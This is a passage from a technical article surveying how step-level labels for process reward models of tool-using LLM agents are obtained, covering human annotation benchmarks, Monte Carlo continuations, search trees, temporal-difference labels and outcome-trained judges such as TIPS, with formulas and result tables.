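| HotpotQA | Successful | 82.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| GAIA | Failed | 27.1 | 10.2 | 62.6 |
| GAIA | Successful | 80.9 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| BFCL | Failed | 64.3 | 3.9 | 31.9 |
| BFCL | Successful | 91.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| τ²-bench | Failed | 47.3 | 4.7 | 48.0 |
| τ²-bench | Successful | 89.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

An attempt's outcome labels its steps fairly well if the attempt succeeded, but poorly if it failed. If we weight the rows by their number of steps, about 8% of the steps in successful attempts are incorrect, while about 45% of the steps in failed attempts are correct. In failed BFCL attempts, 64.3% of the steps are correct, so the outcome would mislabel them. These percentages count inherited errors as incorrect steps, so without the propagation rule, more steps in failed attempts would count as correct.

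The tasks differ partly because agents fail at different points. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors occur in the first step, often as a badly formed tool call, and the rule can then label many of the later steps −1. In τ²-bench, agents tend to start well and go wrong later, when they break a company policy or misread a new request.

Outcomes can still be useful for training. If an agent attempts a task many times, a correct opening step will appear in both successes and failures, so its good and bad labels will partly cancel out. But this takes many attempts and works less well for long tasks, where two attempts seldom reach the same situation.

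The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of how good an agent is. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before making more errors.

### Pairs of right and wrong actions

A labeller can also compare two actions in the same situation instead of judging one on its own. The labeller then doesn't have to choose between probability of success and progress, because both rank the two actions the same way.

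*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 pairs of actions collected from four tool-use benchmarks, including BFCL. Each pair has one action labelled right and a plausible one labelled wrong, along with the history so far and descriptions of the tools. Two procedures produced the pairs, and both rely on a reference for how to do the task.

In offline sampling, a model receives the reference trajectory up to some step and proposes the next action. If that action is equivalent to the reference action, Li and colleagues discard the case. Otherwise, they label the reference action as right and the proposed action as wrong. They never carry out the proposed action, and the next case continues from the reference trajectory.

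In online sampling, a model attempts the whole task, and Li and colleagues keep only the failures. Another language model reads the failed attempt alongside the reference, finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected action. The corrected and original actions form the pair. Li and colleagues name two sources for this procedure, BFCL and ToolSandbox, which supply nearly 80% of the benchmark.

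In one BFCL case, a user asks the agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The action labelled wrong gives the copy command the files' full paths, which would work on most computers. But this environment's copy command accepts only files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folder first. A labeller who knows what the user wants but has not read the tool's description would probably prefer the wrong action.

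Li and colleagues then used three models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, to check whether the supposedly right action in each pair was strictly better. They kept a pair if all three answers were yes and dropped it if all three were no. People checked some of the split cases. On a random sample of 100 model-verified pairs, human judgements matched the labels 96% of the time.

The 96% figure is reassuring, but one later result does not fit it well. When Li and colleagues tested models on the finished benchmark, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku picked the labelled action in only 44.1% and 45.9% of the BFCL pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though both had helped to verify the labels. Perhaps they agreed too readily when asked whether a particular action was the better one, or perhaps many of these pairs had split votes. The 96% covers the whole sample and may not hold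 for the BFCL part.

### Demonstrations and checklists

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduces a PRM of the same name for agents that use websites. To create its training data, people wrote tasks for 50 websites and recorded themselves doing them. After project managers discarded 15% of the data, 851 tasks remained, with 9,473 human actions. For each action, several models proposed alternatives, and rules filtered out those that seemed equally valid. The remaining 30,960 alternatives became the rejected actions.

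The filter is needed because a different action is not necessarily worse. To search for a camera, a person might type straight into the search box, while a model clicks on it first. The rules cover this case because both actions target the same element, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee correct labels in general. For their test set, WebRewardBench, they also checked the rejected actions by hand.

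Kim and colleagues first had GPT-4o turn each task and its human trajectory into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five, instead of training the PRM to predict "chosen" or "rejected" directly. They deliberately kept the subgoals coarse. If the person applied filter A and then filter B, the checklist just has "filtering", so an agent can apply them in the other order. They added tasks from an existing dataset and from a model, for a total of about 3,600 checklists. The finished PRM writes a checklist for a new task by itself.

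At each step, the PRM writes a short comment and then assigns "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" to every item. For a checklist with *L* items, the score of action *a* after observation *o* is

$$r(o,a)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right]$$

where *P*ₗ is the probability that the PRM gives to each word for item *l*. Suppose the checklist for buying a camera is to find cameras, filter them, choose the cheapest and add it to the basket. If the PRM is certain that the first item is done, the second is under way and the others have not begun, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

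This score measures how much of the task seems complete, not the probability of success. An agent that leaves a page to log in gets credit only if the checklist includes logging in. Kim and colleagues found related mistakes. In one, the PRM gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. In others, the checklist included filtering on a website that had no filters.

### When several routes are valid

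All these methods can label a valid but unfamiliar route as an error. Suppose the reference trajectory for buying a cheap blue kettle begins by searching for "kettle" and sorting by price. An agent that opens the kitchen category and filters by colour departs from the reference at its first step, but it may well find the same kettle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reference trajectory need not be the only valid solution, so they added the model judges.

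Labelling more data in the same way will not remove this error, because it always counts against routes the demonstrator did not take. A PRM trained on such labels may partly learn how closely an action resembles what a person would do. The problem is likely to grow as agents improve, since better agents will more often have good reason to depart from the reference.

The order of subtasks raises the same difficulty. For ToolSandbox, Li and colleagues told the annotating model to count a skipped or out-of-order milestone as an error. This is right if one milestone depends on another, as when an agent must turn on mobile data before sending a message, but wrong if the order is only a habit of whoever wrote the reference.

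A reference also limits the situations that the labels cover. In offline sampling, every action before the labelled one comes from the reference. In online sampling, the history stops at the first error. Web-Shepherd's pairs also follow the human trajectory. So none of these pairs shows an agent that has already made a mistake and has to choose between recovering and making things worse. AgentProcessBench includes such steps because its annotators label each entire attempt.

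Researchers differ on whether to show human annotators a reference. Lightman and colleagues withheld full solutions from the PRM800K labelers to avoid biasing them towards one path. Zheng and colleagues provided solutions for ProcessBench because annotators hesitated over the harder problems without them. Fan and colleagues also provided references for labelling agents' steps. A reference makes labelling faster and more consistent, but some of that consistency may come from annotators preferring the same route.

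### Time and expertise

Agent steps are often easier to understand than competition math, but they take much longer to read. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the largest human labeling effort so far, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA collected 67,264 labels on agents that operate a desktop computer. They divided each task into an average of 9.2 subgoals. For every step, the annotator records which subgoal the agent is pursuing, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress and whether it completes the subgoal.

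An attempt averages 55 steps, each with a screenshot, and takes an annotator 5 to 20 hours to label. The whole dataset took more than 5,000 person-hours, or roughly 18 minutes per step. Annotators were not allowed to use language models, and a reviewer labelled each attempt separately before seeing the annotator's work.

| Source | What annotators label | Background required | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
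| Lightman and colleagues, PRM800K | Each line up to the first error | At least 75% agreement with the researchers on 30 test questions | Not comparable |
| Zheng and colleagues, ProcessBench | The first wrong step | Doctoral-level mathematics | First three annotators unanimous on 48–67% of flawed solutions and 80–96% of correct ones, among those kept |
| Fan and colleagues, AgentProcessBench | Every step, three labels | Computer science degree and a year with language models | Kappa 0.767 |
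| Wang and colleagues, OSWorld-Pro | Every step, four labels | Usually a bachelor's degree and six months of similar annotation work | Kappa 0.847–0.987 |

The agreement figures measure different things, so they do not show that agent steps are easier to label than math. OSWorld-Pro's high values are also partly due to its design. It kept only tasks whose subgoals have to be done in order, and it defined progress as an observable change, so checking that a file has been saved does not normally count. These choices make labels more consistent but give little credit for gathering information, which AgentProcessBench can label +1.

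The remaining disagreements also differ in kind from those in math, where whether a line of algebra follows from the one before has a definite answer, even if an annotator can't find it. In OSWorld-Pro, agreement was lowest for feasibility and progress. A subgoal may look impossible until the agent opens the right submenu, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a code change that adds a feature but introduces a bug is progress. Settling the second case requires a clearer definition of progress rather than more expertise.

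Models can label steps far more cheaply than people. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled all 305 OSWorld-Pro attempts for about $250 and came close to human performance at recognising completed subgoals, but it did much worse on feasibility and progress.

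## How are step labels estimated by running the agent onward?

A person or a judge model that labels steps has to decide which actions are good. Sampling needs only a program that checks the final result. Math-Shepherd labelled lines of math this way, by having a model finish the solution several times from each line. The same procedure for one action of an agent is:

1. Return the environment and the agent's history to the point just before the action.
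2. Carry out the action and see how the environment responds.
3. Let the agent continue to the end of the task, then check the result.
4. Do this N times and average the results.

If *R*ᵢ is 1 when continuation *i* succeeds and 0 when it fails, the label is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i$$

This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the action value Q. When a task gives partial credit, as WebShop does for a purchase that meets only some of the requirements, the label estimates the expected score instead of the probability of success.

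A common shortcut is to restart after the environment has responded, so that all N continuations share one response. Xi and colleagues, for example, start from the state that the action led to. This makes no difference if the same action always gets the same response. Otherwise, the label measures the state that the action happened to reach. The airline agent that cancels a booking before securing the last seat on another flight loses that seat half the time. Restarting after the cancellation gives a label near 0 if the seat is gone and near 0.8 if it isn't, while the action value is 0.4.

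### How noisy the labels are

The standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q(1-Q)}{N}}$$

With 8 continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error of a step's label is 0.18. If two actions have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and each is labeled from 8 continuations, the worse one will get the higher label about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 continuations per step.

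Many datasets use a hard label instead, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds. With 8 continuations, this rule marks a step with a 10% chance of success as good 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

| True chance of success | Standard error of the average, N = 8 | Hard label is 1, N = 8 | Hard label is 1, N = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.08 | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 99.6% | almost 100% |
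| 90% | 0.11 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

More continuations make the average more accurate, but they make the hard label more lenient. The hard label also hides the difference between a 50% and a 90% chance of success, which is often what matters when an agent chooses between two reasonable actions.

Estimating a step's success rate takes fewer continuations when the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails from that step. A standard error of 0.1 requires 25 continuations at a success rate of 0.5, but only 5 at 0.95. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses this for math problems, starting with six continuations per step and adding more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. The same idea should work for agents, though six continuations can mislead, since a step with a 60% chance of success will produce six successes in a row about 5% of the time.

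### What it costs to label every step

Suppose an attempt has 30 turns and each step gets 8 continuations, which also run to turn 30. A continuation from step 1 takes 29 more turns, one from step 2 takes 28, and so on. The total is

$$8\times(29+28+\dots+1)=8\times 435=3{,}480$$

For the same number of turns, the agent could make 116 complete attempts. The number of turns grows with the square of the attempt's length, so labeling one attempt at a 55-step computer task in OSWorld-Pro would take nearly 12,000 turns. Labeling math solutions scales the same way, but the model only has to write text for each line of math. An agent also has to wait for web pages, tools or a simulated customer, and the customer is often another language model that costs money to run.

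### Getting back to an earlier state

A model can continue an unfinished math solution from its text alone, but an agent can continue a task only if the environment is also in the state its text history describes.

Replay restores the environment by starting a fresh copy and repeating the recorded actions. It needs no model output and works well in deterministic software such as WebShop's. In the 30-turn example, it adds another 3,480 actions, as many as the continuations take. A snapshot avoids this repetition by saving a copy of the environment, such as τ-bench's database or a virtual machine's memory and disk. The snapshot takes storage and has to include everything that can affect later steps.

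Replay fails when the environment is random. A simulated customer may answer the same question differently the second time, so the recorded history no longer matches the conversation. The experimenter can instead reuse the recorded replies up to the restart point and have the customer model generate new ones only after it. This works because the conversation is the only state the customer model needs, but it would not work in a shop where other customers keep changing the stock.

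Replay and snapshots cannot undo an action's effects outside the system that the experimenter controls. Restoring the agent's computer does not recall an email, reverse a payment or return a live website to yesterday's version. Researchers therefore mostly use simulators such as ALFWorld and WebShop, or fixed collections such as an old copy of Wikipedia.

Restoring states also takes time that token counts do not capture. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that a tree-based training method in ALFWorld generated about a third fewer tokens per update than plain GRPO but took 7.2 minutes per update instead of 3.4. They suggest that the extra time went into restoring states and branching one level at a time.

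A restored environment also keeps facts that the agent has not yet discovered. In the earlier refund example, the customer turns out to have a non-refundable ticket. Before the agent looks up the booking, its chance of success is 0.6, averaged over both kinds of ticket. But every restored copy contains the same non-refundable ticket, so about 30% of the continuations will succeed whether they start before or after the lookup. Labels within this attempt will therefore not show the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 that would make an unlucky lookup look like a mistake. A PRM given only the agent's history will still learn to score the lookup at 0.6, because its training data will also include customers with refundable tickets.

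### Comparing the agent with an expert

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses continuations to find where an agent departs from a successful expert attempt and does worse. Its method, IPR, gives the agent the expert's first few steps and lets it finish the task. A scorer then runs five continuations after the expert's next action and five after the agent's. The scorer is a copy of the agent saved after it learned from expert attempts, and it stays fixed while the agent improves. The agent's action counts as a mistake if the average reward of its continuations is lower than that of the expert's by more than a set threshold, and the agent's own attempt also earned a lower reward than the expert's.

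In ALFWorld, where an attempt either succeeds or fails, the threshold is 0.5, so the expert's action needs at least three more successes out of five than the agent's. If both actions lead to success half the time, a gap this large in the expert's favour will appear by chance in about 5% of cases. In WebShop the threshold is only 0.01, so almost any difference between the averages is enough, and the filtering depends more on the requirement that the agent's attempt earned less.

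Xiong and colleagues checked the WebShop labels against a hand-written rule for scoring pages. The continuations ranked the two actions in the same order as the rule up to 82% of the time, with stronger scorers matching the rule more often. The rule scores a page of search results by the best product on it, and a product page by the best available combination of options, so it measures what an ideal shopper could still buy. A weak scorer's rankings can therefore differ from the rule's even if its continuations accurately measure its own chances of success.

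The whole training procedure took 5.3 hours on WebShop, versus 2.5 hours for a method that compares only complete attempts. WebShop tasks take few turns. Computation grows quadratically with the number of turns, so the difference would be larger on long tasks.

### Pooling complete attempts

Choudhury runs the agent on each task several times from the beginning, rather than restarting it partway through, and records in a table which attempts passed through each combination of state and action. The label for an action in a given state is the average result of the attempts in which the agent took that action in that state.

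Suppose the agent tries four times to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Three attempts begin by going to the counter, and two of these succeed, so that action gets a label of 2/3. The fourth begins by going to the fridge and fails, so that action gets 0. The environment never has to be restored to an earlier state, and the attempts can run in parallel. Choudhury found this much simpler than a tree search.

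Separate attempts rarely reach the same state, because the state is the entire history. If the agent has a 70% chance of repeating the same action at each turn, a second attempt will share the first ten actions only 3% of the time. Choudhury collected 10,000 attempts per round across ALFWorld's 3,257 training games, or about three per game. After the first few turns, most labels will come from a single attempt and equal that attempt's result.

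Labels like these are poor judgements of correctness, but they are noisy, unbiased estimates of value. A PRM that gives similar scores to similar histories can average out some of the noise.

That may take more attempts than are available. Choudhury found that training on labels from 10,000 attempts was unstable, and steadied it by changing the label to

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

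Here *A*^μ is the action's advantage under a reference policy μ, estimated from many more attempts, and α was 0.5. The reference policy succeeded on only 65% of tasks, but its advantages were less noisy than the new labels.

### Search trees

A search tree shares attempts in a more deliberate way. Each node is a state, each branch is an action, and new attempts start from states already in the tree. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, build one tree per task by repeating four operations 40 times:

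1. **Selection.** Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the highest value of the formula below, until there are no more children.
2. **Expansion.** Sample five actions from the agent and merge any that are identical.
3. **Simulation.** Run one continuation from each new state, with the agent always taking its most likely action.
4. **Back-up.** Update the averages of all the states on the way back to the root.

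The selection formula is

$$V(s_j)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s_{\text{parent}})}{1+N(s_j)}}$$

where V is a state's average result so far, N is its number of visits, and *c* is 0.5. The square root is large for states with few visits, so the search tries them even if their average is low. For the back-up, suppose a state has an average of 0.5 over 4 visits, and three new children give results of 1, 1 and 0. Its new average is (4 × 0.5 + 2)/(4 + 3), or 0.57.

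One tree can use up to 200 continuations, but each contributes to the labels of all the states on its path. Xia and colleagues discard states with fewer than three visits because averages over so few visits are the noisiest. The remaining averages lie between how well the agent does on average and how well it does when it chooses its best actions, because the search visits promising actions more often than the agent would choose them.

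Lin, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, go all the way to the best actions. Their label is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

where the maximum is over the next actions in the tree, *r*ₜ is the reward at this step, and the discount γ is 0.9. Suppose one of eight continuations succeeds, two turns after the action in question. Averaging gives 0.125, while the maximum gives 0.9², or 0.81. Without the discount, and with results of 0 or 1, this is the hard label again.

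The maximum is a reasonable label here because the agent should do better than its own average. When Lin and colleagues use the PRM, the agent samples several actions at each turn and takes the one with the highest score. If it can reliably recognise the one good continuation, the higher label is appropriate. But if that continuation succeeded by luck, the label is too high, because the agent couldn't reliably repeat that success. In an ablation that used the labels to select training data, the maximum did better than the average, which was only slightly better than giving every step the final reward.

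Lin and colleagues also limit the size of the tree by branching only in the first 3 steps in WebShop and the first 8 in ALFWorld, and by no longer exploring a branch once it has ended with a reward of 0. This saves a lot of sampling, but a step with a 50% chance of success may get a label of 0 after a single unlucky attempt. They also rescale the labels so that the lowest in each tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An action that leads to a mediocre purchase can therefore get a 1 if the tree contains nothing better, and labels from different tasks are no longer on the same scale.

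### Using the PRM's own predictions

Xi and colleagues run 16 complete attempts per task, then reduce the noise in the labels with temporal-difference learning, which uses the PRM's later predictions to help set the targets for earlier ones. If the PRM's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 during an attempt, the earlier steps can get some credit before anyone knows the result.

Let *M*ₜ be the PRM's current score for step *t*. The label comes from three formulas:

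$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma M_t-M_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

$$\hat{Q}_t=\hat{A}_t+M_{t-1}$$

The difference δₜ is the change in score at step *t*. The second formula, generalised advantage estimation, adds up this change and all later ones, with less weight on changes further ahead. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight falls. The label for the last step is instead the result *R*. After each batch of labels, Xi and colleagues update the PRM and use the new version to compute the next batch.

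The formulas become easier to interpret if there is no discount (γ = 1) and *R* replaces the PRM's score at the last step, T. Most terms then cancel, leaving

$$\hat{Q}_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k}+\lambda^{T-t}R$$

The label for step *t* is a weighted average of the final result and the PRM's scores from that step onward. The table shows the labels for an invented four-step attempt that fails.

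| Step | PRM's current score | Label, λ = 0.95 | Label, λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 4 | — | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.5, the first two steps keep most of their value, and the labels fall sharply at step 3, where the PRM's scores indicate the attempt went wrong. This is useful if the PRM is right, but early in training it may not be. With a high λ, the labels depend less on the PRM and more on the noisy result. Xi and colleagues use 0.95. In a six-turn WebShop attempt, this gives the result a weight of 0.95⁵, or 77%, in the first step's label, so the labels are close to plain outcome labels. In a 20-turn attempt, the weight drops to 38%, and the PRM's scores matter more.

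Xi and colleagues compared this method with Monte Carlo labelling. For the latter, they ran one attempt per task and 16 continuations from each step of that attempt. Monte Carlo labelling used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, 2.8 times on BabyAI (a grid world with doors, keys and boxes), and 1.5 times on math. These ratios are modest because the attempts were short. For an attempt of T turns, the ratio should be roughly (T − 1)/2, which is 2 for five turns and more than 14 for thirty.

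The temporal-difference labels also produced better PRMs on all three tasks. This result is less convincing because the Monte Carlo labels were hard labels, which are 1 if any continuation succeeds. With 16 continuations, a step with a 10% chance of success would be labeled 1 about 81% of the time. Averaging the outcomes of the same continuations would have required no extra runs and might have narrowed the gap. The Monte Carlo PRM was also trained on steps from only one attempt per task, compared with 16 for the temporal-difference PRM.

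### Sampling only where a judge points

Jung and colleagues run fresh continuations, but only around one short stretch of an attempt. Their method, PROVER, adds step-level credit to GRPO. If one, two or three of the eight attempts at a task succeed, a language model acts as a judge. It reads the shortest successful attempt, can search the failed ones for a recurring difficulty, and selects a stretch of up to four turns that overcame it. The agent then runs eight continuations from just before the stretch and eight from just after it:

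$$\hat{\Delta}=\hat{V}_{\text{after}}-\hat{V}_{\text{before}}$$

If the difference is positive, training adds it to the advantage of every word the agent wrote in that stretch. Otherwise the attempt keeps its ordinary GRPO advantage. The judge only selects which stretch to check, so its mistakes waste continuations but cannot directly assign credit.

The extra sampling added between 2.4% and 16.8% to the tokens that a 4-billion-parameter agent generated in training. The increase was smallest in ALFWorld, where the agent soon succeeded so often that few tasks qualified for it. More tasks qualify when the agent is weaker. To match PROVER's number of rollouts in ALFWorld, Jung and colleagues had to give plain GRPO 8 or 9 attempts per task with the 4-billion-parameter agent, but 11 or 12 with an agent half that size.

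A difference between two averages is noisier than either average. If both success rates are 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 0.25. Keeping only positive differences then introduces a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. A stretch with no effect will show a positive difference 40% of the time, and its average bonus will be about 0.10. The judge's choices still seem to be informative. On search tasks, 58.5% to 72.4% of the selected stretches had a positive difference, depending on the judge, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen ones.

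The difference equals the advantage only if the environment's responses during the stretch are predictable, which Jung and colleagues assume. Suppose the airline agent cancels first and the last seat happens to stay free. Its chance of success was 0.7 before the cancellation and is now 0.8, so the cancellation receives a bonus of 0.1, although its true advantage is −0.3. The method examines only successful attempts, and these would contain this mistake mainly when it did no harm.

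### When a wrong step still leads to success

In math, the best-known objection to Monte Carlo labels is that a model may recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one. Xie and colleagues found that hard labels from seven models matched the human labels in PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps. This helps explain why, in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, labels from sampled continuations did worst at locating errors.

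If a step label is meant to estimate value, the agent's chance of finishing the task from that point, it should count continuations that recover from a mistake. Suppose an agent opens the wrong page, and five of eight continuations go back and finish the task. A label of 0.625 is then a fair estimate of its chance of success. Likewise, a low label after a sensible action is accurate if this agent usually fails from there.

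The method that improves correctness labels would make the agent's labels worse. Xie and colleagues have a language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrects the step in question. This raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%. For the agent on the wrong page, it would count all five recoveries as failures and give the wrong click a label of 0, as if it were irreversible.

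The objection still applies to hard labels, which do not measure value, and to cases where the final check accepts attempts it should reject. If an agent issues a return without the customer's confirmation and τ-bench passes the attempt, running more continuations will make the label more precise but will not correct it. A purchase that meets the request by accident affects an average less, because the accident will not happen in every continuation.

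### Whose continuations?

A step label estimated from continuations depends on the agent that produced them. Suppose an agent has to raise 200 prices in a spreadsheet and can either write a formula or edit the cells one by one. A weak agent might succeed 20% of the time with the formula and 40% by hand, while a strong one might succeed 95% of the time with the formula and 60% by hand. Labels from the weak agent would favor editing by hand and labels from the strong agent would favor the formula, and both sets would be correct for the agent that produced them.

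Xiong and colleagues use the same scorer in every round, so labels from different rounds are comparable. But as the agent improves, the labels increasingly reflect a weaker agent's chances of success, and may teach the improved agent to keep editing cells by hand. Choudhury collects new attempts after each round of training and penalises the new policy for moving far from the one that produced them. Jung and colleagues use continuations from the current policy, which keeps the estimates up to date but requires sampling new continuations throughout training.

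Using a stronger agent to continue from each step does not always give better labels, even when the budget allows it. The more mistakes the agent can recover from, the less its labels distinguish good steps from bad, as with the provers in Setlur and colleagues' work.

Labels from one agent can still be useful for another. Xia and colleagues collected labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and used the resulting PRM to choose among five attempts by each of five other agents. All five agents scored higher on average than with a single attempt, by 2.9 to 12.6 points. But Qwen2.5-14B, which gained 7.2 points overall, fell from 80.0 to 48.3 on one set of tool-use tasks.

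## Can step scores be learned without any step labels?

Labeling steps by hand takes people's time, and estimating labels takes many extra runs of the agent. The final result of an attempt is much easier to obtain. TIPS trains a judge to predict that result, and iStar compares successful attempts with failed ones. InversePRM learns from an expert's demonstrations, without using results.

### A judge that learns from results

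When a language model judges whether a solution is correct, it often checks the steps first. One problem, for example, is to find the value of 0 raised to an enormous power, and the solution uses the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, detected that the solution had swapped the base and the exponent, and so judged the answer wrong.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, turn this habit into a training method, TIPS:

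1. The judge reads a problem and a solution, or an agent's task and trajectory, divided into steps.
2. It writes out its reasoning, then a verdict on each step and a verdict on the final result.
3. It does this several times for the same input. Each try earns 1 if the verdict on the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step verdicts do not affect the reward.
4. GRPO makes the whole text of the better tries more likely, including the reasoning and the step verdicts.

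Suppose the judge checks a flawed solution four times. Twice it finds the mistake and marks the answer wrong, and twice it misses the mistake and marks the answer right. Training then makes the reasoning that found the mistake more likely, even though no label showed where the mistake was. However, an attempt that identifies the wrong step as the mistake but still marks the answer wrong gets the same reward.

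*RL Tango* (2025) had already rewarded a verifier mainly for its final verdict, and used its step verdicts as rewards for a second model that solved the problems. The goal of TIPS is to produce the step verdicts themselves. For math, Fan, Cong and colleagues trained on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, in only 100 batches of 32.

### How much a result reveals about the steps

Fan, Cong and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

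$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

All the quantities are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

- *R* is what the model has computed from reading the problem and solution, before it writes any reasoning.
- *Z* is the reasoning it then writes.
- *Y* is the set of true step labels, and *D* is the true result.
- *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) is the information that the reasoning adds about the step labels.
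- *H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the result before the reasoning.
- *P*ₑ is how often the judge's verdict on the result is wrong, and *H*_b(*P*ₑ) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability.
- *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*) is the uncertainty about the result that would remain if one knew every step label.

The proof starts from the fact that when a judge is seldom wrong, little uncertainty about the result remains, at most *H*_b(*P*ₑ), so its reasoning must have removed the rest. At most *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*) of the information that the reasoning supplied can be about the result but not the steps, so the remainder must be about the steps.

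The numbers below are invented for illustration. Both judges are wrong about 10% of results.

| Bits | Math-like task | Agent-like task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty about the result before reasoning | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uncertainty left by a 10% error rate | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Uncertainty left once the step labels are known | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Guaranteed information about the steps | 0.38 | 0.03 |

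If correct steps almost always lead to a correct result, the judge needs information about the steps to predict the result well. Otherwise, it can predict equally well from other evidence. The 0.03 is only a minimum, so the agent judge's reasoning may contain much more information about the steps.

The bound also does not guarantee that the judge can locate an error. A result is either right or wrong, so the bound can never exceed one bit, and a judge that detects only whether a solution contains a mistake could satisfy it. In an eight-step solution, the first error can be at any of the eight steps or absent, and identifying the right case takes about 3.2 bits if all nine are equally likely. Tests are therefore needed to show whether TIPS trains the judge to locate errors.

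### Error location in math

TIPS raised the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a math solution. The table compares the resulting model with models trained on other labels.

| Model | Source of training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Humans (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
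| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None, only prompted | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Sampled continuations, with noise reduction | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | Final results | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None, only prompted | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final results | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None, only prompted | 87.9 |

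The human-labelled model has an older base and scores each step without writing out reasoning, so its score of 56.5 does not show that human labels are worse than results for training. The three rows for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are a better comparison. Training that model on labels from sampled continuations made it slightly worse at finding errors than it was with prompting alone, while TIPS improved it by 13.9 points.

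TIPS needs the model to write out its reasoning. When Fan, Cong and colleagues had the model output only its verdicts, TIPS raised F1 by just 0.7 points and made the verdicts on results less accurate. The model's answers hardly varied from one try to the next, so GRPO had little to compare.

Perhaps TIPS simply makes the model better at math. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that using reinforcement learning to train a model to solve problems also makes it better at locating errors. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned to reason this way, scored 83.5 and 83.7 on ProcessBench without any PRM training. When Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems, its F1 rose along with its accuracy.

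Better problem solving does not seem to explain the gains from TIPS. The Instruct model scored 53.3% on the AIME 2026 competition both before and after TIPS, and its score on another competition fell. As a control, Fan, Cong and colleagues also trained the same model to solve problems, and its ProcessBench F1 fell from 63.8 to 62.8. This is weaker evidence, because the training barely improved the model's problem solving.

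A judge can also learn to predict results without learning to find errors. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, verdicts on results improved quickly, but F1 for finding errors peaked early and then declined. A version of the model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did not decline this way. Fan, Cong and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy on results levels off and the judge's answers start getting shorter, since checking for both requires no step labels.

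Even when the judge finds the right step, its explanation may be wrong. Two annotators with PhD-level training read the Instruct judge's output on 60 solutions. The judge located the first error correctly in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those.

Getting better at locating errors also did little to help the model choose between solutions. When the thinking model chose from eight solutions, its average accuracy over five math datasets was 72.8% before TIPS and 73.3% after. Taking the most common answer gave 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%.

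### Smaller gains on agents

For agents, Fan, Cong and colleagues trained on 2,905 trajectories from the same four sources as the human-labelled AgentProcessBench. They excluded tasks that closely resembled those in the benchmark. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Test | Measure | Before TIPS | After TIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench | F1 | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| AgentProcessBench, average | First-error accuracy | 43.7 | 49.1 |
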